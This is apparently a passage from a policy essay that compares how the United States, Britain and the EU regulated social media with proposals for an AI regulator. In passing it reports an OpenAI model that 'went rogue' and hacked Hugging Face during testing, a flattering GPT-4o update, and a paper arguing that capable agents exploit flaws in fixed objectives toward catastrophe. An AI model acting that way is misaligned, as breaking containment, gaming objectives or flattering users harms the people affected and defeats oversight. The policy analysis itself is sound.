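In both industries, companies know far more than anyone else about how their systems behave. Narayanan knew of only two published studies by major platforms on the effects of their own algorithms. After the Hugging Face breach, AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI for details. The company promised to publish a technical report after completing its review but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

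AI companies also face commercial pressure similar to Facebook's. Facebook weakened a safety measure when people opened the app less often, and an AI company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a good argument for rules that bind every competitor, since a careful company would then have less to lose.

Both industries also reach huge numbers of people before any outsider has checked the product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that a single default personality could not suit them all. Some expert testers had doubts about the flattering update, but OpenAI released it because other test results were good. OpenAI reversed the mistake within days, whereas Facebook took years to deal with reshares. Quick corrections weaken the case for requiring approval before every update, though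 they can't undo what users have already done on a chatbot's advice.

### Where the comparison is weaker

A recommender only chooses what people see. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice or operate a computer, and its developer can't list all its uses in advance. This weakens the case for detailed early rules, because officials would have to guess which uses to regulate, but strengthens the case for early monitoring by a body with a broad remit, since dangers may appear in a field that no existing agency covers.

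Developers also train general models on many signals, but the single-objective argument can still apply, because several measures together can leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved their result for any incomplete set of measures, and OpenAI's update went wrong because several training signals interacted badly.

Most harms attributed to platforms are diffuse and build up slowly, while some of the harms people fear from AI would be sudden. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An incompetent agent would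 be fairly safe because it would struggle to get even one change accepted, but a superhumanly capable one could find extreme ways to improve its score.

If that danger is real, the case for early regulation is much stronger, because nobody can correct or compensate for a catastrophe afterwards. The best reply is that the proof describes an ideal system that knows its environment and pursues an objective nobody revises. Neither the proof nor Facebook's history shows how close today's models are to such a system.

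The Hugging Face breach is more direct evidence, though the damage disclosed in July was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the breach when he called for a pause in advanced AI development. It supports the narrower conclusion that containment can fail during development. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that one of the models involved had not been released. A review just before that model's public launch would therefore have come too late.

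Slow harms can also justify acting early, because they are hard to measure later. Platforms usually test a change by comparing users who have it with users who don't. Narayanan points out that this method can't detect damage to democracy, because such damage affects both groups.

Platforms mostly carry other people's speech, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so an AI company can't blame another author for dangerous advice. This makes regulation easier to justify. The best counterargument is that it also makes lawsuits more promising, so there may be less need for new rules. The eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection law, and their complaints include the allegation that it gives life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But such lawsuits generally begin after people have been hurt.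 Users' requests also shape what a chatbot writes, and government rules about its answers would still raise free speech questions.

Frontier developers publish safety reports, and some ask for regulation. A week after releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI explained its mistakes, whereas the public learned about Facebook's research from a leak. This openness weakens the case for forcing companies to share information, because outsiders can discover some problems without it.

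The best reply is that the companies still choose what to publish and when. After the July breach, OpenAI announced that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that he realised from the announcement that the company hadn't had such monitoring before. An inspector with the right to ask could have found the gap before the test began. A request for regulation also doesn't show that a company is being open. Zuckerberg publicly called for new internet rules in 2019, the same year Instagram's researchers were writing their slides about teenage girls.

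## How the United States governed social media without a dedicated regulator

Congress never passed the broad internet rules that Zuckerberg asked for in 2019. Platforms in the United States operated under a 1996 liability shield, the general consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and rules they set for themselves. Lawsuits became a serious constraint only in March 2026, when juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta on consecutive days.

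### Section 230

In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service that did not review what users posted, was not liable for defamatory material it carried. Four years later, a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A company that tried to remove abuse therefore took a greater legal risk than one that ignored it. Congress removed this disincentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of something another person posted. The section also protects platforms that take down objectionable material in good faith.

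Courts read Section 230's liability protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received a flood of threats. He sued America Online, saying it was slow to act after he reported the posts, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred the suit. In 2019 another appeals court extended the protection to Facebook's recommendation algorithms. The Supreme Court heard a case on that question in 2023 but decided it on other grounds. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

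Without this kind of protection, a service with billions of posts would have to check each one or delete anything that drew a complaint. But the protection also kept companies' records from the people suing them, because judges usually dismissed these lawsuits before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

### The FTC's settlements

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, so it negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company later breaks it.

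Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, over charges that it had misled users about privacy. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never opened the quiz app that collected it. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty until then.

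The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and came with a new 20-year order. The order required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors, review new products for privacy risks and accept an outside assessor. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false certificate. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Facebook keep collecting data to target advertisements and released its executives from liability. The majority answered that a trial would have taken years and that the agency would probably have won less.

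The order covered only privacy. It did not require Facebook to show anyone its research on teenagers or its News Feed experiments. When managers hesitated over anti-vaccine comments in 2021, an assessor was checking the company's privacy programme but had no duty to look into the comments. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the 2019 order as well and proposed to stop it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta challenged the proposal in court.

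### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook also created the Oversight Board, a panel that includes former judges, politicians, academics and journalists, to review its decisions. The board began taking cases in October 2020. The company funds it through a trust, initially with $130 million.

Users who have exhausted the company's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision to remove or keep a post, and the board chooses which cases to hear. The company must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's broader policy recommendations, but may reject them.

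In 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overturning the company in 14 of them. In its best-known ruling, that May, the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol. But it found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension and told the company to set a definite penalty. Facebook chose two years. At least in a famous case, the board could make the company explain itself and follow its own rules.

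The Oversight Board depended on Facebook for accurate information. The Facebook Files included documents on a programme called cross-check, which exempted many prominent users from ordinary enforcement and covered 5.8 million people in 2020. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming, but it had no power to demand documents. It also could not order a change to the ranking formula, which affected what people saw far more than rulings on individual posts did. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, the board could only criticise the change as hasty.

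### The regulators Congress did not create

Two Senate bills would have given those missing powers to a public body. Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022 and again in 2023, amended to cover AI. It would have created a five-member commission that could write rules, investigate companies and impose penalties. A council of technical experts, company representatives and civil society groups would have drafted codes of conduct for the commission to consider. The commission could also have designated the largest services as "systemically important" and required them to submit to audits and explain their algorithms.

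Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a stronger regulator in July 2023. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act covered competition, privacy, transparency and national security. The dominant platforms would have needed a federal licence to operate, which the new commission could have revoked for repeated and serious violations of the law.

Bennet's proposed audits fit the history of social media better than licensing does. Facebook's most damaging choices concerned ranking and enforcement, and auditors with a right to see the company's experiments could have found them. The threat of revoking a licence is more powerful but less believable, since few officials would want to close a service that most Americans use. But they might have used the threat to bargain for smaller changes.

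Neither bill came to a vote in the full Senate. Many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more harmful material, while many Republicans thought platforms already removed too much. Critics of both bills feared giving a federal commission influence over speech. The Kids Online Safety Act, which relied on the FTC instead of a new agency, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

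### Suing over the design

Lawyers for young users got around Section 230 by suing over the product instead of the posts. A federal appeals court in California had let such a case proceed in 2021. It involved a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men had died in a crash after driving at more than 100 miles per hour with the app open, and their families said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court reasoned that the claim was about something Snapchat had built and did not depend on what anybody had posted.

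The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that her childhood use of social media turned into an addiction and harmed her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, objected repeatedly during the five-week trial that the questions were straying into content.

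The objection is serious because the effect of the scrolling is hard to separate from the effect of what appears on the screen. An endless feed of dull posts would keep few children awake. The companies can also argue that arranging a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a platform can add a stopping point or turn off autoplay without removing any posts. If the appeal courts reject that distinction, many of the other design cases will be at risk too.

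New Mexico sued Meta under a 1970 consumer protection law, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about children's safety. That allegation concerns Meta's own statements, which Section 230 does not cover.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March the New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. The jury set a penalty of $375 million, which equals 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each.

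A day later the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms and in failing to warn young users of the danger. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the fault to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

The verdict does not settle the scientific dispute over how much social media harms teenagers in general. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, which could be true even if the average effect on teenagers is small. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app, but Kaley did not legally have to show that Instagram was the only cause.

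### Appeals, settlements and later trials

In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and by the middle of that month YouTube was also challenging the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

In August a judge decided the second phase of the New Mexico case, ruling that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of the community (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). The additional $567 million brought the total to $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that $420 million of the new money must go to treatment for young people. The judge also ordered better age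 checks, restrictions on how chatbots interact with children, and a limit on minors' time on the platforms, which is 90 hours a month according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The largest settlement came later that month. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta together in 2023, and the first four of them went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had begun his testimony, and jurors expected to hear from Zuckerberg. Instead, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It also agreed to:

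- put a hard cap on children's daily use
- stop push notifications during weekday school hours
- check users' ages more reliably
- limit features that encourage social comparison, such as counts of likes.

The last item resembles Project Daisy, a test in which Instagram hid likes and found no change in overall well-being. Florida did not join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

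Thousands of private lawsuits remain. Courts try a few representative cases first, known as bellwethers, so that both sides can judge what the others are worth. The second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers, but all four companies settled, Snap during jury selection, as Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) describes. The terms are confidential, so other families and companies can learn very little from the settlements.

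More than 1,600 school districts have sued too. The first to approach trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) criticises the district's agreement with Google for releasing the company from responsibility for future harms and entrenching its products in the district's schools. Other districts may receive similar terms.

A separate New Mexico case concerned the privacy promises behind the FTC's 2019 order. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered it to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty. Hendricks (2026) reports in *No corporation is too powerful* that the judge relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for instance, Facebook promised to tell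 people when apps had misused their data, but it notified the users of just two apps out of thousands. Meta's lawyers argued that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements or been harmed by them, and that so large a fine would be unconstitutional. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years.

### Too late, or good enough?

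The timing of the cases about teenagers is the main evidence on whether the United States needed a regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Instagram's researchers write that the app worsens body image for some teenage girls |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal publishes the research |
| 2023 | 29 states sue Meta together |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles return the first verdicts |
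| August 2026 | Meta settles with 47 states |
| December 2026 | The Los Angeles verdict is still under challenge |

More than six years passed between the researchers' slide and the first verdict. Kaley was about 13 when they wrote it and an adult when she won. The verdict came too late to protect her as a child, and a child who joined Instagram in 2019 has probably grown too old for the protections Meta agreed to in 2026.

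Litigation also relied on a leak, because plaintiffs can obtain a company's files through discovery only after they have enough evidence to sue. The states' investigation followed the Journal's articles on Haugen's documents.

Even so, the lawsuits achieved more than many people expected from a country without a platform regulator. They forced executives to testify and won changes to the design of Instagram and Facebook, which the FTC's 2019 order had not changed. The $17 billion settlement is more than three times that order's penalty, although it too equals about a month of Meta's revenue. *3 things districts need to know about the $17B Meta social media* (Arundel, 2026) reports that several attorneys general ranked it among the largest consumer protection deals states have ever won, excluding the tobacco settlements of the 1990s.

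It is also far from certain that an agency would have acted sooner. The FTC had an order in force against Facebook throughout this period but proposed its restrictions on young people's data only in 2023. A new commission with the same narrow powers and no right to see internal research might have done no better.

Courts are poorly suited to making rules for a whole industry. The August settlement binds only Meta, and its competitors can wait for their own cases. Lawyers negotiated the terms, and nobody had to publish a draft or show that a daily cap would improve teenagers' health. The amounts companies must pay are also unpredictable. Meta paid $459 million to resolve cases brought by 46 other states and two territories in the summer of 2026, less than $10 million each on average, and then New Mexico alone won $25 billion over Meta's privacy promises and other statements. Taiwan's fines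 for scam advertisements were far smaller, but Meta could calculate them in advance, and it complied.

Mark Lanier, who won Kaley's case, has said that families shouldn't need jury trials "to solve a problem this big" and called for a permanent fix instead of "case-by-case patches". Lawsuits have worked fairly well as punishment and for making documents public, but the record supports him on prevention, because they did little for the children who used the platforms while the cases were pending. The same delay would be harder to accept for frontier AI, because a developer may release several generations of models before a court finishes a case about the first.

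## What platform regulators in Britain and the European Union have achieved

Britain and the European Union each gave a public body the power to demand documents from platforms, investigate them and fine them, rather than leaving them to the courts. Neither created a new agency. Ofcom, which already regulated telecoms, post and broadcasting, enforces Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, national authorities supervise most online services, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest ones. Congress never set up a platform regulator, and these two regimes are the nearest thing to a trial of one.

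### How the two systems work

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people, about 10% of the EU's population, use each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must first assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, algorithms or use of their services. These risks include illegal content, damage to elections, and harm to children or public health. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

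The company must then reduce the risks it has found, for example by changing how it ranks posts. It also chooses and pays an outside auditor to check once a year whether it has met its duties. It publishes the assessment and the audit with confidential passages removed. Independent researchers can collect public data from the platform, and since October 2025 researchers approved by a national authority can also request internal data.

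The Commission can require documents, inspect premises and make a company explain its algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it opens a formal case and may issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The case can end with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or with binding commitments to change, which work much like a settlement. A company that ignores a decision faces further penalties for each day of delay. Banning a platform is a last resort and requires a court's involvement.

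The British law covers many more services, including small forums. Each must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, the risk of harm to them. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures. A company that adopts these measures is treated as complying with the duties they cover, but it may use other methods if it can show that they meet those duties.

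Britain has no compulsory annual audit, but Ofcom can appoint an expert to examine a company at the company's expense, and can require the company to run tests and demonstrate its systems. An American regulator would have needed a similar power to get a better study of Instagram and teenagers. Researchers have weaker rights in Britain than in the EU, because Parliament has only given ministers the power to create an access scheme.

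Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be roughly $20 billion in Britain and $12 billion in the EU. Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service.

This takes a lot of staff. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that 450 people now work on online safety (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that Ofcom expected to spend £169 million on preparing and starting the regime by spring 2025. The Commission planned to have about 200 people enforcing the DSA by the end of 2025. In both systems the larger companies pay the running costs through fees. CAISI's budget is much smaller.

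### From statute to first fine

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | October 2023 | October 2022 |
| First major duties | January 2025 (15 months later) | August 2023 (10 months later) |
| First fine | October 2025 (24 months after the statute) | December 2025 (38 months after the statute) |

The EU's duties began sooner because legislators wrote them into the DSA itself. In Britain, most duties had to wait while Ofcom consulted on codes and guidance. The duties to protect children from harmful content on social media began only on 25 July 2025, 21 months after the Online Safety Act became law and six years after the government first proposed it. *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs (Woodhouse, 2026), puts full implementation at mid-2027.

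Cheshire defended the long wait by saying that Ofcom can't judge a company's response until it has a code to judge it against, which is true of the system Parliament chose. The EU started early but was also slow to impose penalties. The Commission took more than two years after the duties began to complete its first case against a large platform. Britain's first fine came sooner largely because it was small. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information.

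### The Commission's cases

The Commission issued its first DSA non-compliance decision on 5 December 2025, fining Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in a case it had opened two years earlier. It found that X misled users by selling its blue "verified" tick without meaningfully checking who was buying it, that X's public library of advertisements was incomplete and hard to use, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. All three breaches concerned transparency, and the Commission could prove them without showing that anything on X had harmed anyone, which is probably why it decided them first.

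Later cases have looked more closely at how companies manage risk. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, called it the biggest DSA penalty yet. The same month, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the Commission found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook violated the Act. Kaley's lawyers had cited much the same features to the Los Angeles jury.

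On 3 December 2026 the European Commission turned to the scam advertisements that Meta's leaked documents had described 13 months earlier. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports that millions of deceptive advertisements had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The preliminary findings concern Meta's risk assessment and its measures to reduce the risk. They are not yet a ruling, and Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms them, it will have punished a company for assessing and managing a risk badly, not only for hiding information.

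Settlements have sometimes been much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and by August had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The rewards were new and earned little, so giving them up cost the company far less than redesigning its main feed would. Meta has also given commitments to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

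The EU's courts have mostly supported the Commission's choice of which companies to regulate. Peers records that Zalando and Amazon lost challenges to their designation as very large platforms, though both have appealed.

### Ofcom's fines and investigations

Ofcom started with smaller providers. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from its head of online safety to the House of Lords. Only two providers had paid, and their payments totalled £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

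Most of the companies in these early cases were small and based abroad. Griffiths explains that Ofcom chose them because they posed specific dangers to people in Britain, and that some had deliberately arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. The first investigation, which began in April 2025, concerned a suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in Britain. Ofcom took 13 months to fine the forum, which is a very long time when a site may be encouraging people to kill themselves.

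The law is part of the problem. Ofcom can't get a court order cutting off a service merely because it hasn't paid a fine, and even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to act in an urgent case, with appropriate safeguards.

An investigation can change a company's behaviour even if the company never pays the fine. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced age checks.

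In 2026 Ofcom moved on to the largest companies. It started by writing to TikTok and YouTube in March to ask how they would make their recommendation feeds safer for children. According to Our Safer Schools (2026), a safeguarding service, neither committed to significant changes, and both said their feeds were already safe.

Ofcom began a formal investigation of X in January over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. X now also reports to the regulator every quarter on how it deals with suspected hate and terror content, and Ofcom announced the first report in October (Ofcom, 2026). In September, Ofcom opened an investigation into the age checks of Aylo, which runs Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026).

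The October case against Meta is the most relevant to AI. Ofcom (2026) is investigating whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it. Many people want a similar duty to assess risks before release to apply to AI models. But Meta did not need Ofcom's approval to launch the feature, and children could already use it when Ofcom opened its investigation.

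### What changed for children

Ofcom surveyed children aged 11 to 17 in March and April 2025, before the children's duties began, and again in November and December. It asked what they had come across in the previous four weeks. Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026) gives the results:

| What children reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
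| The most harmful types, such as content on suicide and self-harm | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that upset or scared them | 29% | 24% |

Only the last line suggests an improvement. The rise in bullying content was statistically significant. Results also differed between companies. The share of children who named TikTok as a source of the most harmful content rose from 35% to 42%, while YouTube's share fell from 32% to 25% and Facebook's from 30% to 23%.

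Ofcom's first statutory review of the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (October 2026), made a longer comparison, covering the first nine months of the duties. It found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content.

The Act may have had an effect despite these figures. Ofcom had no comparison group of similar children whom the law didn't cover, so it can't say what would have happened without the Act. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) points out that the measure counts how many children saw such material, not how often each child saw it. A girl who used to see fifty posts about self-harm a month and now sees five would count the same both times. But the Act's duties to protect children were supposed to keep the worst material away from them altogether, and nearly a third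 were still seeing it.

The law has most clearly changed what companies do about age checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all now have age checks.

It is less clear how far the age checks keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 after the checks had begun. In a month, 54 of them opened at least one pornography site. Almost two-thirds of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, so many children probably met an age check and left. But about half of the 54 also reached sites without checks.

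One 14-year-old boy had also taken part in an earlier phase of the study, when he visited only Pornhub. This time he tried 25 sites and spent nearly half of his hour on a single one without age checks. The study can't establish a trend from one boy, especially since the researchers changed their methods between phases, but Ofcom's other evidence is consistent with his case. Many sites that introduced checks lost a lot of traffic, and some without them became more popular. Around 20,000 pornography sites receive British visitors, too many for Ofcom to pursue them all.

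There is much less evidence on the effect of written risk assessments. In December 2025 Ofcom reported on the first assessments it had received, and Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* lists the faults Ofcom found. Many companies named no senior person as responsible, and several did not explain how they would check whether their safety measures worked. Companies often dealt only briefly with risks from design features, such as an algorithm that makes harmful posts more visible.

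### The case against the regulators, and the replies

Some of the sharpest criticism of Ofcom comes from people who helped to create the Act. Four of them gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister, thought the law allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work inspired the Act's general duty of care, observed that Ofcom's codes had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as age checks and systems for taking down illegal posts.

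Parliament chose a general duty so that officials wouldn't have to keep updating a list of dos and don'ts. The codes have partly turned that duty back into a list, and a company that follows the list counts as meeting the duty even if its feed causes a problem the list leaves out. Ofcom found that personalised feeds were the most likely route to harmful content, and feeds are where it has had the least success in getting companies to change.

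The witnesses still wanted to keep the Act. Wright argued that new harms keep appearing, so an unchanged figure for exposure might mean the regulator was just about keeping up. He may be right, but the same argument could excuse almost any result, and he offered no measurements to support it. Woods made a better case for patience, arguing that enforcement has barely begun and that companies would have less reason to comply with the present rules if Parliament started again.

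Critics also complain that risk assessment produces paperwork instead of safety, and the faults in the early British assessments support this complaint. But a written assessment gives the regulator something definite to test. The Commission's scam case and Ofcom's case about Instants would both be weak without a company's duty to look for risks in advance. Audits, however, are hard to defend on present evidence as long as companies choose and pay their own auditors.

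The effect on free speech is a more serious objection. After the children's duties began, BBC Verify found that X had restricted a speech in Parliament about grooming gangs and footage of a man searching through rubble in Gaza for his family, although the footage showed no bodies. Irandoost and Parry describe these and similar cases in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC contacted the company.

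Defenders correctly reply that the Act did not require any of this, and that it requires companies to give particular regard to lawful expression. But a company risks an enormous fine if it shows children too much and very little if it hides too much, so it will tend to hide too much.

The US government has attacked both laws as censorship of Americans. After the decision against X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. 4chan has sued Ofcom in an American court. The Commission's best answer is that nearly half of the companies on its list of very large services under the DSA are not American, by Peers's calculation, and that the €550 million fine was against a Chinese company. An American regulator would avoid the complaint about foreign interference but would have to comply with the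 First Amendment, which does not bind Ofcom or the Commission at home.

### Lessons for an AI regulator

This record is a good reason for Congress to write the most urgent duties into the statute, with dates. The EU did so and had duties in force within a year. Duties that depend on an agency's codes may take effect two years later, which is too slow for frontier AI.

Specific duties have also worked better than general ones so far. Companies introduced age checks because the law specifically required them, but made few comparable changes to their feeds, which the law covered in broader terms. A general duty to manage risk is still worth having for dangers nobody foresaw, but it shouldn't be the only duty.

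An AI agency would need to be able to act quickly, at least temporarily, as Ofcom's 13 months dealing with the suicide forum and its request for urgent powers show. If the agency had to complete an investigation before it could stop a dangerous test, it would be little use in an emergency.

A federal AI agency should also start collecting data before its rules take effect. Ofcom's results are disappointing, but people can debate them sensibly only because it surveyed children beforehand. The AI agency might count serious security incidents for a year or so before any new duty begins.

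An American AI agency could find companies and collect fines from them more easily than Ofcom can, because few companies can build a frontier model and most of the leading ones have offices and assets in the United States. But people who dislike the restrictions on an American model may be able to download a foreign one, much as users have moved to sites without age checks.

No one yet knows whether heavy fines will make the largest platforms redesign their feeds, or whether courts will uphold fines for poor risk management. Researchers have had access to internal data under the DSA for only a year, too little time for many studies to appear.

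The most direct test of these tools on AI has only just begun. In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier, as a very large search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports. It will then have to assess the chatbot's systemic risks and undergo an outside audit. The duties apply to the service people in Europe use, so they will provide little evidence of how well the same tools would work on a model still in training.

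## The case for a new agency, premise by premise

Britain and the European Union put existing bodies in charge of their platform laws. In his 2021 essay for Brookings, Korinek argued that the United States should create a new body for advanced AI, called the AI Control Council. It would fund research on direct control, and it would oversee companies' use of AI so that their aims fit the public interest.

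The Council would decide which systems to oversee. Korinek suggested choosing them by the size of their neural networks, the computation behind them, or their reach, both in how many people they interact with and how widely their effects spread. Companies running those systems would have to assess the systems' effects on the public, and what they had to examine would vary by system. The developer of AlphaFold, a tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, might have to examine whether someone could use it to create a new pathogen. The developer of a language model might have to report on misinformation and the manipulation of consumers.

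The Council could carry out its own audits and experiments to check what companies told it. If it found a serious risk, it could order remedies and enforce them. It would also publish what it learned so other developers could avoid the same mistakes. Korinek did not propose licensing, so a company would apparently not need permission before training or releasing a model.

His precedents were the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Transportation Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he dated to the onset of aviation and of the nuclear age. Congress acted later than that, creating the aviation agency in 1958, 55 years after the first powered flight, and the other two opened in 1967 and 1975. Earlier federal bodies had overseen both industries, so the modern arrangement developed in steps. Congress does create agencies for new technologies, but often only after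 people have died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also gained its powers in steps, after several serious tragedies, as the lawyer Andrew Tutt noted in a blog post, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016).

### Other proposals, from advice to licensing

Korinek's Council came after several other designs. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed one of the mildest, in Brookings' *The case for a federal robotics commission* (2014). His commission would have employed a handful of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, legislators and courts about robots and AI. Calo thought it highly undesirable to put such a young technology under a general enforcement regime.

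In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban them. A developer seeking a certificate would hand over the system's complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win compensation. If the system had no certificate, its developers and sellers would be liable even if they had been careful, and the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Developers could test uncertified systems without this strict liability if they followed the agency's rules, which might forbid testing on networked computers.

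In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed an agency that could keep the most complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. He suggested requiring 95% statistical confidence that a self-driving car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the human rate in 2012. The agency could also approve a system for limited use, such as driving only on highways. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a general-purpose model, which has no single task to measure.

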